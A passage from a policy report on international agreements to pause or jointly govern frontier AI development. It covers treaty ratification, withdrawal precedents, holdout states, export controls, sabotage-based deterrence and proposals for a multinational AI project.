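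The European Union matters mainly because of the Dutch and German firms in the chip supply chain. The European Commission usually negotiates for the Union under instructions from the member governments. Those governments then conclude the agreement, in most cases with the European Parliament's consent. If an agreement covers powers that the members have kept for themselves, all 27 must ratify it too. National security is one of those powers, so inspections of military sites would almost certainly need every member's approval.

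In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up a trade agreement between the European Union (EU) and Canada. Wallonia gave way after about two weeks, and the EU began applying most of the agreement in 2017 without waiting for all the national parliaments to approve it. A similar arrangement could let the trade provisions of an AI agreement start early.

### Senators, voters and companies in 2026

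Neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate, the share needed to approve a treaty, since the 1960s. Republicans went into the November 2026 elections with 53 seats and could not have reached 67 even by winning every Democratic seat on the ballot. Democrats would have had to gain 20 seats. An AI treaty put to the new Senate will therefore need votes from both parties.

Perkovich believes almost all Republican senators would reject any treaty that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would agree to. This view has some support, since at most two of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START are still in the Senate. But Perkovich wrote this when a Democrat was president. If Kreps and colleagues are right, Republican senators would judge a treaty from Trump quite differently.

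In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Several technology companies and investors had wanted the provision, so the vote is one sign that senators of both parties will resist AI companies. However, many senators were defending their own states' laws, and their vote to leave states free to regulate is weak evidence of whether they would accept a national cap under an agreement with China.

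Polls show wide support for caution, but the wording of the questions matters. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute that year, 64% said either that superhuman AI should never be built or that it should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines two positions, and only the first rules out superhuman AI permanently.

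Neither poll asked whether people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or a limit that cost them money. Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that little data exists for most other countries.

Voters may also pay less attention than these figures suggest. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from just before the New START vote, in which most Americans supported the treaty but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, finds little evidence that arms control affects elections and concludes that leaders have room to support it. AI could be different because many more people use it at work than ever thought about arms control, and they would soon notice an agreement that raised prices or eliminated jobs.

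Companies, by contrast, will pay attention from the start. Putnam expects groups to have special influence over ratification when the burden of a deal falls mainly on them. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours stronger safeguards.

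The industry is therefore divided, which gives negotiators an opportunity. Chemical companies supported a treaty that allowed inspections of their factories because they would have lost sales if their governments had stayed out. If members of an AI agreement traded advanced chips only with each other, some American companies might have a similar reason to want their government to join. Chipmakers and data centre owners would still have to believe that they could earn more from permitted work than from an unlimited race.

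### Why two-thirds of the Senate cannot keep a president in

Even the most demanding way of approving an agreement does little to prevent a later withdrawal. In Mulligan's account of American practice, Congress ended four treaties with France in 1798 by passing a law, presidents and legislators usually shared the decision during the nineteenth century, and presidents began to withdraw alone in the twentieth. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who was right. In 2002 a federal court also dismissed a suit by 32 members of Congress over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

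The next confrontation was over the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before a president gave notice of withdrawal, but the first Trump administration gave notice without waiting. In 2020 the Justice Department advised that the law was unconstitutional because only the president has the power to leave treaties, an opinion that binds officials but not the courts.

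| Agreement | Legal form | How American participation ended | Main circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Non-binding commitment | Withdrawal in May 2018, with no notice period | Inspectors had found Iran in compliance; Trump wanted a better deal |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Treaty, approved 93–5 | Withdrawal in August 2019, after six months' notice | Russia had deployed a forbidden missile |
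| Open Skies (1992) | Treaty | Withdrawal in November 2020, after six months' notice | The United States accused Russia of restricting flights |
| New START (2010) | Treaty, approved 71–26 | Expiry in February 2026 | The treaty allowed only one extension |

The Iran deal had the weakest domestic support. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting it, two short of the 60 needed. President Obama could keep the United States in the deal despite opposition from a Senate majority, but the Republicans, who led that opposition, won the next presidential election, and President Trump withdrew from the deal.

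The other cases show that broad approval doesn't keep a country bound permanently either. Thirty years after the INF Treaty passed with only five votes against it, one president could end it. Formal treaties at least gave the other parties six months' warning. Wolfsthal considers open withdrawal better than Russia's habit of secretly violating treaties it stays in, because withdrawal gives the other side time to react.

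Perkovich thinks this record has led many countries to question whether the United States is a trustworthy negotiating partner. Chinese officials would probably expect a new administration to abandon an arms agreement when it saw an advantage in doing so. Inspectors cannot solve this form of the trust threshold problem, because China might be sure that the current president will comply and still doubt the next one.

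Suppose each incoming American president has an 80% chance of keeping an AI agreement. One or two presidential terms will begin during a five-year agreement, so its chance of survival is 80% or 64%. Five will begin during a 20-year pause, so its chance is 33%. Even at 90% per president, the pause has only a 59% chance of surviving. These figures are illustrative and leave out China. They also assume that presidents' decisions are independent, although each president would find it harder to leave an agreement that several predecessors from both parties had kept.

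Congress can make leaving a treaty more awkward. If it implements the treaty with a law that caps training runs, that law stays in force after a president withdraws, unless Congress wrote it to lapse or later repeals it. A president could enforce the law weakly, but companies that broke it would risk prosecution under the next president. Congress can also try to forbid withdrawal, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without a new law or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president who accepted the Justice Department's view would consider that bar unconstitutional. A law capping training runs would probably protect an AI agreement better than a ban on withdrawal, because it restricts companies directly.

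### Fixed terms and notice periods

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without either country having withdrawn. It ran for ten years from 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years, which Presidents Biden and Putin used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but the two governments had made no formal arrangement by the time it expired. A longer treaty would have needed fresh approval, when relations were too poor to negotiate one.

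The five-year AI agreement that Finke recommends could end the same way, since the parties would have to agree to extend it. If the United States and China each have a 70% chance of wanting an extension, and their decisions are independent, there is a 49% chance that both will want one. An agreement that continued unless both chose to end it would be safer, but governments would be more reluctant to sign it.

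Finke acknowledges another weakness of fixed terms. Companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years buying chips and preparing large training runs, so the race might resume faster than it stopped. They could also concentrate their lobbying around the date of the renewal decision.

Finke proposes that a member wanting to leave early give four months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to complete, so members who gave notice when construction began could resume training by the time the outsider was ready.

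Four months is fairly short notice for leaving an international agreement. Finke cites a study of 86 such agreements, about 72% of which had longer notice periods. The Paris climate agreement requires a year's notice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice and allowed no exit before the end of 1936. Wolfsthal wants future arms agreements to have considerably longer notice periods than past ones.

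The two recommendations differ because they guard against different dangers. Finke's short withdrawal period protects members from an outsider, while a long one protects them from each other by giving the remaining members time to respond when one decides to race. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

The scenario also assumes a limit near the size of the largest current training runs, but MIRI's limit is far lower. A country with 10,000 H100 chips could reach MIRI's limit in a little over two days, and the country might be able to install that many chips in an existing building in much less than four months. With a limit that low, members would need either a shorter notice period or monitoring good enough to detect the chips arriving.

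If the United States or China gave four months' notice that it was leaving, it would have to obey the limit during that time, but it could move its chips into place and test its software on small runs. With 100,000 H100s, a run of Grok 4's estimated size would then take about 116 days. The other country would have roughly eight months between the notice and the finished model, enough to start its own run if it had kept its data centres working and its researchers employed. Each government would therefore want to keep that capacity ready throughout the pause, and each would see the other doing so.

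## States that refuse

A third country could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement even if the United States and China both complied with it for decades. A holdout is a state that refuses to join an agreement or leaves it. Governments refuse for different reasons, so an offer that persuades one may not persuade another.

### Four kinds of holdout

A free-rider wants other states to stop building dangerous AI but doesn't want to make the same sacrifice. It might welcome laboratories that members of the agreement have closed, much as tax havens attract companies from countries with higher taxes.

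Some governments will want what the agreement forbids. A government with a powerful enemy may think it needs advanced AI as a weapon, and one that has spent heavily on data centres may want to profit from them.

A supplier controls a needed part of the chip supply, as Taiwan does. It may not want to build frontier AI itself, but members can't track chips that leave its factories unrecorded, and it can demand a lot in return for its help.

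A leaver is a state that joins an agreement, takes the chips and knowledge that members share, and then withdraws. This is hard to prepare for because a leaver looks like any other member until it gives notice.

| Holdout | What it wants | What might change its mind | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | The benefits of others' restraint | Losing trade with members | States that at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
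| State that wants the weapon or the profit | Military strength or income | Protection, compensation or sanctions | India, Pakistan and Israel |
| Supplier | Payment, security or recognition | A special arrangement | Taiwan's nuclear inspections |
| Leaver | Members' technology, then freedom from their rules | Having to give up its chips first | North Korea |

Real states don't always fit these descriptions. Iran still belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and has no known nuclear weapon, but it keeps inspectors out of its most important nuclear sites.

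### Why one capable holdout could be enough

Many agreements work reasonably well without full membership. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today, and the NPT usually gets some of the credit, although four of the nine built theirs outside the treaty or after announcing their exit. Scher and colleagues accept that record but think an AI agreement could tolerate fewer failures, because a non-member creating even one superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

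If they are right, even small risks matter because the risks add up over time. Suppose each capable holdout has a 1% chance of building a superintelligence in any year, independently of the others. Over a 20-year pause, the chance that at least one succeeds is 33% with two such states and 87% with ten. The pause could also end earlier if members left for fear of being overtaken.

Few states have enough chips to train a frontier model today, but better algorithms would let more of them do so. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a training run that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 FLOP in about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). MIRI's draft sets its monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP, so such a run would then go unmonitored even in member states.

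| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | H100 chips for a 100-day run | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 230 | $7 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 77 | $2.4 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 26 | $800,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 9 | $270,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 | $90,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1 | $30,000 |

After about two and a half years, 16 chips, the most the draft allows anyone to keep at an unmonitored site, could complete the run in a hundred days.

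Scher and colleagues expect models below 10^24 FLOP to be safe with current algorithms, so the table understates how much computation a dangerous model would need. But the same arithmetic applies to larger runs. If a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP today, training it in a hundred days would require about 230,000 H100s, costing about $7 billion. Four years later, it would require about 2,900, costing $90 million, which dozens of governments could afford.

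Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on better training methods, training across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. If these limits slowed the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would take about 11 years instead of four.

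A holdout would not have to obey the research limits, but it would lose access to much of the research it now reads for free and might struggle to replace it. But a pause would also leave many technical staff at the top AI companies out of work, and a rich holdout could hire them. Scher and colleagues estimate that these companies have around 5,000 technical staff and suspect that only hundreds are critical. After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments founded a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. A similar scheme for AI researchers would be cheap compared with almost any other way of dealing with holdouts.

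### What members can offer

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they may develop civilian nuclear power with other members' help. The five states that had tested weapons before 1967 also promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country accepted these terms, although many had no plans to build a bomb and so gave up little.

Sharing civilian technology can also help a state make weapons. India never joined the treaty, but it made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

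Scher and colleagues propose a similar bargain, in which only members could own large groups of AI chips or the factories that make them. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need approval from both the United States and China. The proposal is stricter about equipment because chips last only a few years, while a factory could supply a state long after it had left the agreement.

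Access to AI may be a weaker inducement to join than it sounds. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. A state that refused to join could keep running the released models if it had enough chips. Losing access would affect it mainly when its chips wore out or it wanted more of them.

Protection by a powerful state may matter more. Taiwan and South Korea, which both relied on the United States for their defence, gave up their efforts to develop nuclear weapons under American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s. An agreement led by the United States and China would have unusual influence of this kind, because many states depend on one or the other for security or trade. Important exceptions include India and Russia, and North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite depending on China.

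States may also want a say in the rules. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposed a 15-member council that would decide mostly by majority vote. The Security Council's five permanent members would have seats, and the other ten members would be elected. The later version's council has only two members, each with a veto, which gives France or India less reason to join.

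Taiwan needs a different kind of offer, because China claims the island and would be very unlikely to let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT either, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors could monitor its chip factories on similar terms. Under the draft, factories that members cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips, which would be a severe loss for Taiwan. Taiwan would therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, but also good reason to ask for a security guarantee, which China would find hard to accept.

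### Why states stay outside, and how trade can bring them in

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett examines which agreements can survive when no authority can force states to obey. He treats an agreement as stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose each of 20 identical states could give up 10 to provide every state, including itself, with a benefit of 3. No state would act alone, because it would lose 7. If four act together, each gives up 10 and receives 12, for a net gain of 2. All four stay, because if one left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing.

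A fifth member would make the agreement unstable. Each of the five would end up with 5, but any of them could leave and get 12 without contributing, as long as the other four continued. The agreement therefore settles at four members, although all 20 states would end up with 50 each if everyone took part. Barrett concludes that large agreements of this kind tend to last only when cooperation achieves little more than states would achieve separately.

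A minimum membership rule can discourage states from refusing. If the agreement takes effect only when all 20 states join, each knows that it would lose 50 by refusing. But if one state refused, the other 19 could still get 47 each by going ahead without it. The refuser may guess that they will change the rule, so the threat to abandon the agreement is hard to believe.

That threat could be more believable for an AI pause, because the others really might give up if one capable holdout made the pause almost worthless. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) discusses goods like this, which depend on the state that does least. Smallpox eradication was one, since a single country where the disease survived could have reinfected the rest. Vaccination campaigns ended smallpox everywhere by 1977, despite the Cold War.

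A capable state that believes superintelligence would kill its own people has little reason to free-ride on an agreement, but one that doesn't believe this may still want to build superintelligence as a weapon or for profit. Fear of smallpox was not a complete safeguard. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign to eradicate the disease, but also turned the virus into a weapon.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It took effect only after at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later stopped exporting to them. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund to help them pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified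 the protocol.

Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade limits, which become more effective as membership grows. Suppose a state saves 10 by staying out but loses 0.5 for each member that refuses to trade with it. It does better by staying out if there are fewer than 20 members and by joining if there are more. Once the agreement in this example passes 20 members, it can keep growing with little further pressure.

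An AI agreement could set its minimum participation by share of computing power. The United States and China have received about 82% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, so a 90% requirement would mean a few other states had to join too. Trade limits would work as long as members controlled the supply of chips. But the ozone comparison makes an AI agreement look easier than it would be, because industry found affordable substitutes for most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and no country expected to gain a decisive military advantage by keeping them.

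### Export controls and sanctions

Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need permission to sell non-members other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced processes, a standard manufacturers reached around 2011. Modern phones, laptops and many cars contain such chips. Losing them would hurt a country far more than losing AI chips alone, so the threat might be very effective. Carrying it out would also harm people who had no part in the decision, and members' own companies would lose customers.

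Members could further increase the pressure on holdouts by refusing to rent them computing power. Scher and colleagues would allow such rentals at first, since inspectors would be monitoring the chips anyway.

Nuclear history suggests that sanctions often fade when they conflict with other aims. After India's 1974 test, a group of supplier countries began to coordinate controls on nuclear exports. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on them. It waived many of these within months and lifted most of the rest in 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the supplier countries made an exception that let India buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the NPT, so India got much of what the treaty offered its members while keeping its weapons.

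Israel faced even less pressure. American presidents pressed it during the 1960s to admit inspectors and sign the treaty, but President Nixon dropped the matter in 1969. All three states wanted the bomb for reasons that trade could not remove. India feared China, Pakistan feared India, and Israel feared its neighbours.

The controls still made weapons slower and more expensive to build, and may have discouraged other states from trying. A ten-year delay was valuable when the aim was to keep the number of nuclear states small, but it would be less valuable in an AI pause if algorithms kept improving.

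North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 1993, but suspended the decision one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors, which its partners never finished. The deal broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal and argued that one day's notice was enough, because it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

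The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and strengthened them several times. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences were not enough to stop its weapons programme. The 1994 freeze did more while it lasted. Inspectors could see that the plutonium reactor was idle for about eight years. This inducement delayed North Korea for longer than any threat did, but it also gave the government time to pursue a different route to the bomb.

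Finke expects reputation to be the main restraint on great powers, but reputation is most valuable if states with and without advanced AI will keep profiting from trade with each other. A state leaving an agreement would care much less about its reputation, and less about sanctions, if it expected superintelligence to make it self-sufficient.

### Force and the case of Iran

Iran was a member of the NPT and under inspection in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that the second war also hit nuclear facilities.

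The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). That is a serious setback for any weapons programme, but Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was 440.9 kilograms, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have been unable to since June 2025. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the first war. They had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began.

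In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. According to Associated Press, Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. A government that has just suffered air strikes has an obvious reason not to reveal where its remaining material is, though Iran may be using these complaints as an excuse.

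Iran has not left the NPT, though some of its politicians want it to. In September 2026 a member of parliament proposed an urgent bill to withdraw, and *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) describes lawmakers arguing that membership brings "nothing but losses". Another lawmaker replied that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026, in Arabic). He thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing an exit earlier could harm the country further. By 15 November, a senior lawmaker was calling withdrawal a "serious national demand" in Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Press TV is a state broadcaster, so the remark may be intended partly to put pressure on foreign governments.

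Other states could conclude that building nuclear weapons protects them better than staying in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran stayed in the treaty without a known weapon and was bombed, while North Korea left, built weapons and has not been attacked. A government deciding whether to admit AI inspectors might worry that their reports would help an enemy choose targets.

Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. Israel also destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Force seems to work best against a programme concentrated at one site in a country too weak or distracted to start again. An AI programme might be concentrated at one large data centre, but destroying the data centre would not destroy copies of its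 models kept elsewhere or the knowledge of its staff.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

One proposal would rely on threats between rivals from the start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let another build a superintelligence, because the builder could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, in which case everyone might die. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was complete, and a government that expected this would have less reason to begin.

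They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. They consider it the default, because large AI projects are hard to hide or protect, and states need only recognise their situation. They reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. They treat terrorists and small pariah states separately, and would deny them AI chips.

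Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want rivals to explain in advance how they would respond to different projects, leave data centres unfortified, and build them far from cities. They also want inspections, so that a state doesn't attack a data centre that only serves customers.

The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the state, its project costs 20, and sabotage stops the project with probability *s*. Racing is then worth 100(1 − *s*) − 20 on average, so the threat deters the state only if *s* is above 80%. If rivals also impose a punishment worth 50 whenever they stop the project, *s* only has to be above about 53%. Punishment makes deterrence easier but a wider war more likely.

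Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, report a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so a determined government may as well try. In the calculation, it risks only the 20 it spends. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping every project. They argue that protecting a project takes money and time away from research, and that a state that insists on protecting one reveals its intentions while others can still respond.

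MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Even the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept going at a slower pace. If the games are realistic, threats alone would not produce a pause, though they might gain some time for safety research.

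#### Unclear red lines

Deterrence also needs a red line, an act that will trigger a response. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully automated AI research, in which AIs design their successors without human help. MIRI objects that waiting until then leaves the response very late, and that such research is difficult to see from abroad. AI's share of research rises gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Threats are supposed to win access for inspectors, but the state making them would need that access to know when to carry them out.

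Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that rivals would struggle to identify an attacker and might be unable to retaliate, which makes the comparison with nuclear weapons misleading. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on stopping a project in advance, so it needs neither retaliation nor attribution. They also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested that line.

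This is a fair point about threats in general, but the power grid example is weak because states have many reasons not to destroy another country's grid and strong commercial reasons to automate AI research. A company could also cross a vague line by accident while trying to improve its products.

MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at something visible such as manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Inspectors could then see a violation long before it became dangerous. But the United States and China already do both, so they would first have to agree on what to give up, which would require something much like a treaty.

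#### Escalation

Threatening sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. A government with poor intelligence might attack a harmless project, or the victim might mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates these dangers, with or without their proposal. They suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer war to being left behind. Clear warnings and a gradual response should make misunderstandings less likely.

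A race would tempt states to attack even if nobody proposed a doctrine of doing so. But publishing a doctrine could also make attacks seem more acceptable, and officials who have prepared a response may be quicker to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons and could do comparatively little harm to the United States. China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, so the Iranian case is poor evidence of how the United States or China would respond to an attack by the other.

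### How MIRI's coalition would enforce a pause

Scher and colleagues would also allow force, but within an agreement that includes limits on AI and inspections of members from the start. A member suspected of cheating would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

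These actions range from sabotage to military attack, and any member could take them against another member or a non-member. The member taking action would need credible evidence of forbidden AI development, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it would have to try sanctions or other pressure first. It could not seize territory or try to change the target's government, and it would have to announce what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, and the council would review the action afterwards.

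| | *Superintelligence Strategy* | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What may trigger a response | Projects that threaten the balance of power, above all fully automated AI research | Forbidden training, research or chip use |
| Who decides to act | Any state that feels threatened | Any member with credible evidence |
| Steps before force | Warnings and gradual escalation | Complaints, sanctions and other pressure, except in an emergency |
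| Review afterwards | None | By the United States and China |
| Role of inspections | They make deterrence more stable | They are part of the agreement from the start |

Scher and colleagues state the threat openly because they think clear consequences deter better and written limits may prevent abuse. The limits would help if members followed them, but a state that wanted to weaken a rival could claim it had credible evidence, attack, and face a review only after the damage was done.

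The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A holdout that trained a medical model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could fall under that presumption, even though several companies had already used more compute than that by 2025. The proportionality requirement should rule out an air strike in such a case, but governments would judge the case differently.

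#### Is enforcement by force legal?

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, and argue that the speed of AI may require states to act before an attack. The Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would extend this to an imminent attack, but far fewer to a project that might become dangerous in a year or two. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

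An AI agreement could not easily change this. A treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't accepted it, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties where they conflict. Members might be able to consent to some enforcement against themselves, but not on behalf of a holdout. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once governments understand what a superintelligence could do. That may well happen, but a holdout would be the last to accept the new norms.

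#### Vetoes

The Security Council could make enforcement lawful, but any of its five permanent members can block a resolution. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions on North Korea in 2022, and in 2024 Russia ended the work of the UN experts who monitored the existing ones. A state that refuses an AI agreement could expect similar help from a friendly permanent member.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran partly solved the problem of Security Council vetoes. UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that voting rules can't make unwilling states carry out a decision. An AI agreement could use the same procedure to impose sanctions on a smaller state, provided the United States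 and China were both prepared to apply them.

The United States and China would also each have a veto in MIRI's Executive Council, so if one broke the agreement, the other would have to respond alone. Their relationship would then be much like the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which sabotage is the main threat. They would at least know more about each other's data centres than rivals without an agreement would.

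Withdrawal raises the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, let the others remove or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. They know of no close precedent. A small country might comply to avoid an attack, but a great power that had decided to leave would be unlikely to hand over its most valuable technology. They therefore mention stronger options, such as devices that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or placing important data centres in third countries. Both governments would have to accept these arrangements at the beginning, when neither would be sure the other meant to stay.

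## What a joint AI project would require

In a joint project, governments put some or all of their chips, researchers and models into an institution that none of them fully controls. They have to agree on what to stop, as they would in a pause, and also on what to build and who may use it.

### Who would take part

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most demanding design. One highly secure institution would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and members would ban training runs above about 10^24 FLOP everywhere else. MIRI later chose the same limit for its pause. The United States and China could lead the consortium, and every other state could join. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether governments would accept such a ban.

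People use "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, for at least two ideas. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the term for a global civilian project that countries and companies would join gradually. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a mainly European institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with a lot of AI talent and some computing power, but not enough of it to compete alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead proposes a project joining the United States and eight allies, modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,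 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions, including a US-led partnership of allies.

| Proposal | Members | China's place | National frontier projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | All states that sign | Possible co-leader | Banned |
| Global CERN for AI (Brundage) | A small group of countries and companies that grows | Not settled | The joint project gradually overtakes them |
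| European CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) | EU and neighbouring states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Not a founder | Continue |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Middle-sized economies | Outside | Continue |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | The US and eight allies, then others | Invited to join later | Need approval above 10^27 FLOP |

Allies can start a project more easily than rivals can, but a project without China does not end the race with China. The bridge-power partnership might add a third competitor. Abecassis and colleagues want it mainly to keep member countries from depending on American or Chinese AI, and expect it to give those countries more influence over global rules. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the computing cluster for it about $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could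 afford. Another piece from Forethought advises middle powers against trying, because catching up with the United States looks very hard.

European governments have so far done much less than these designs require. The European Commission has announced RAISE, a scheme to support AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations' *Raise the bar submission* says RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real CERN for AI.

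### The site and the model weights

Whoever controls the territory where a data centre stands could seize it. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want a neutral site and suggest a country like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. A small country may struggle to supply enough electricity, though. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much power and land. Singapore also could not defend the site against either great power.

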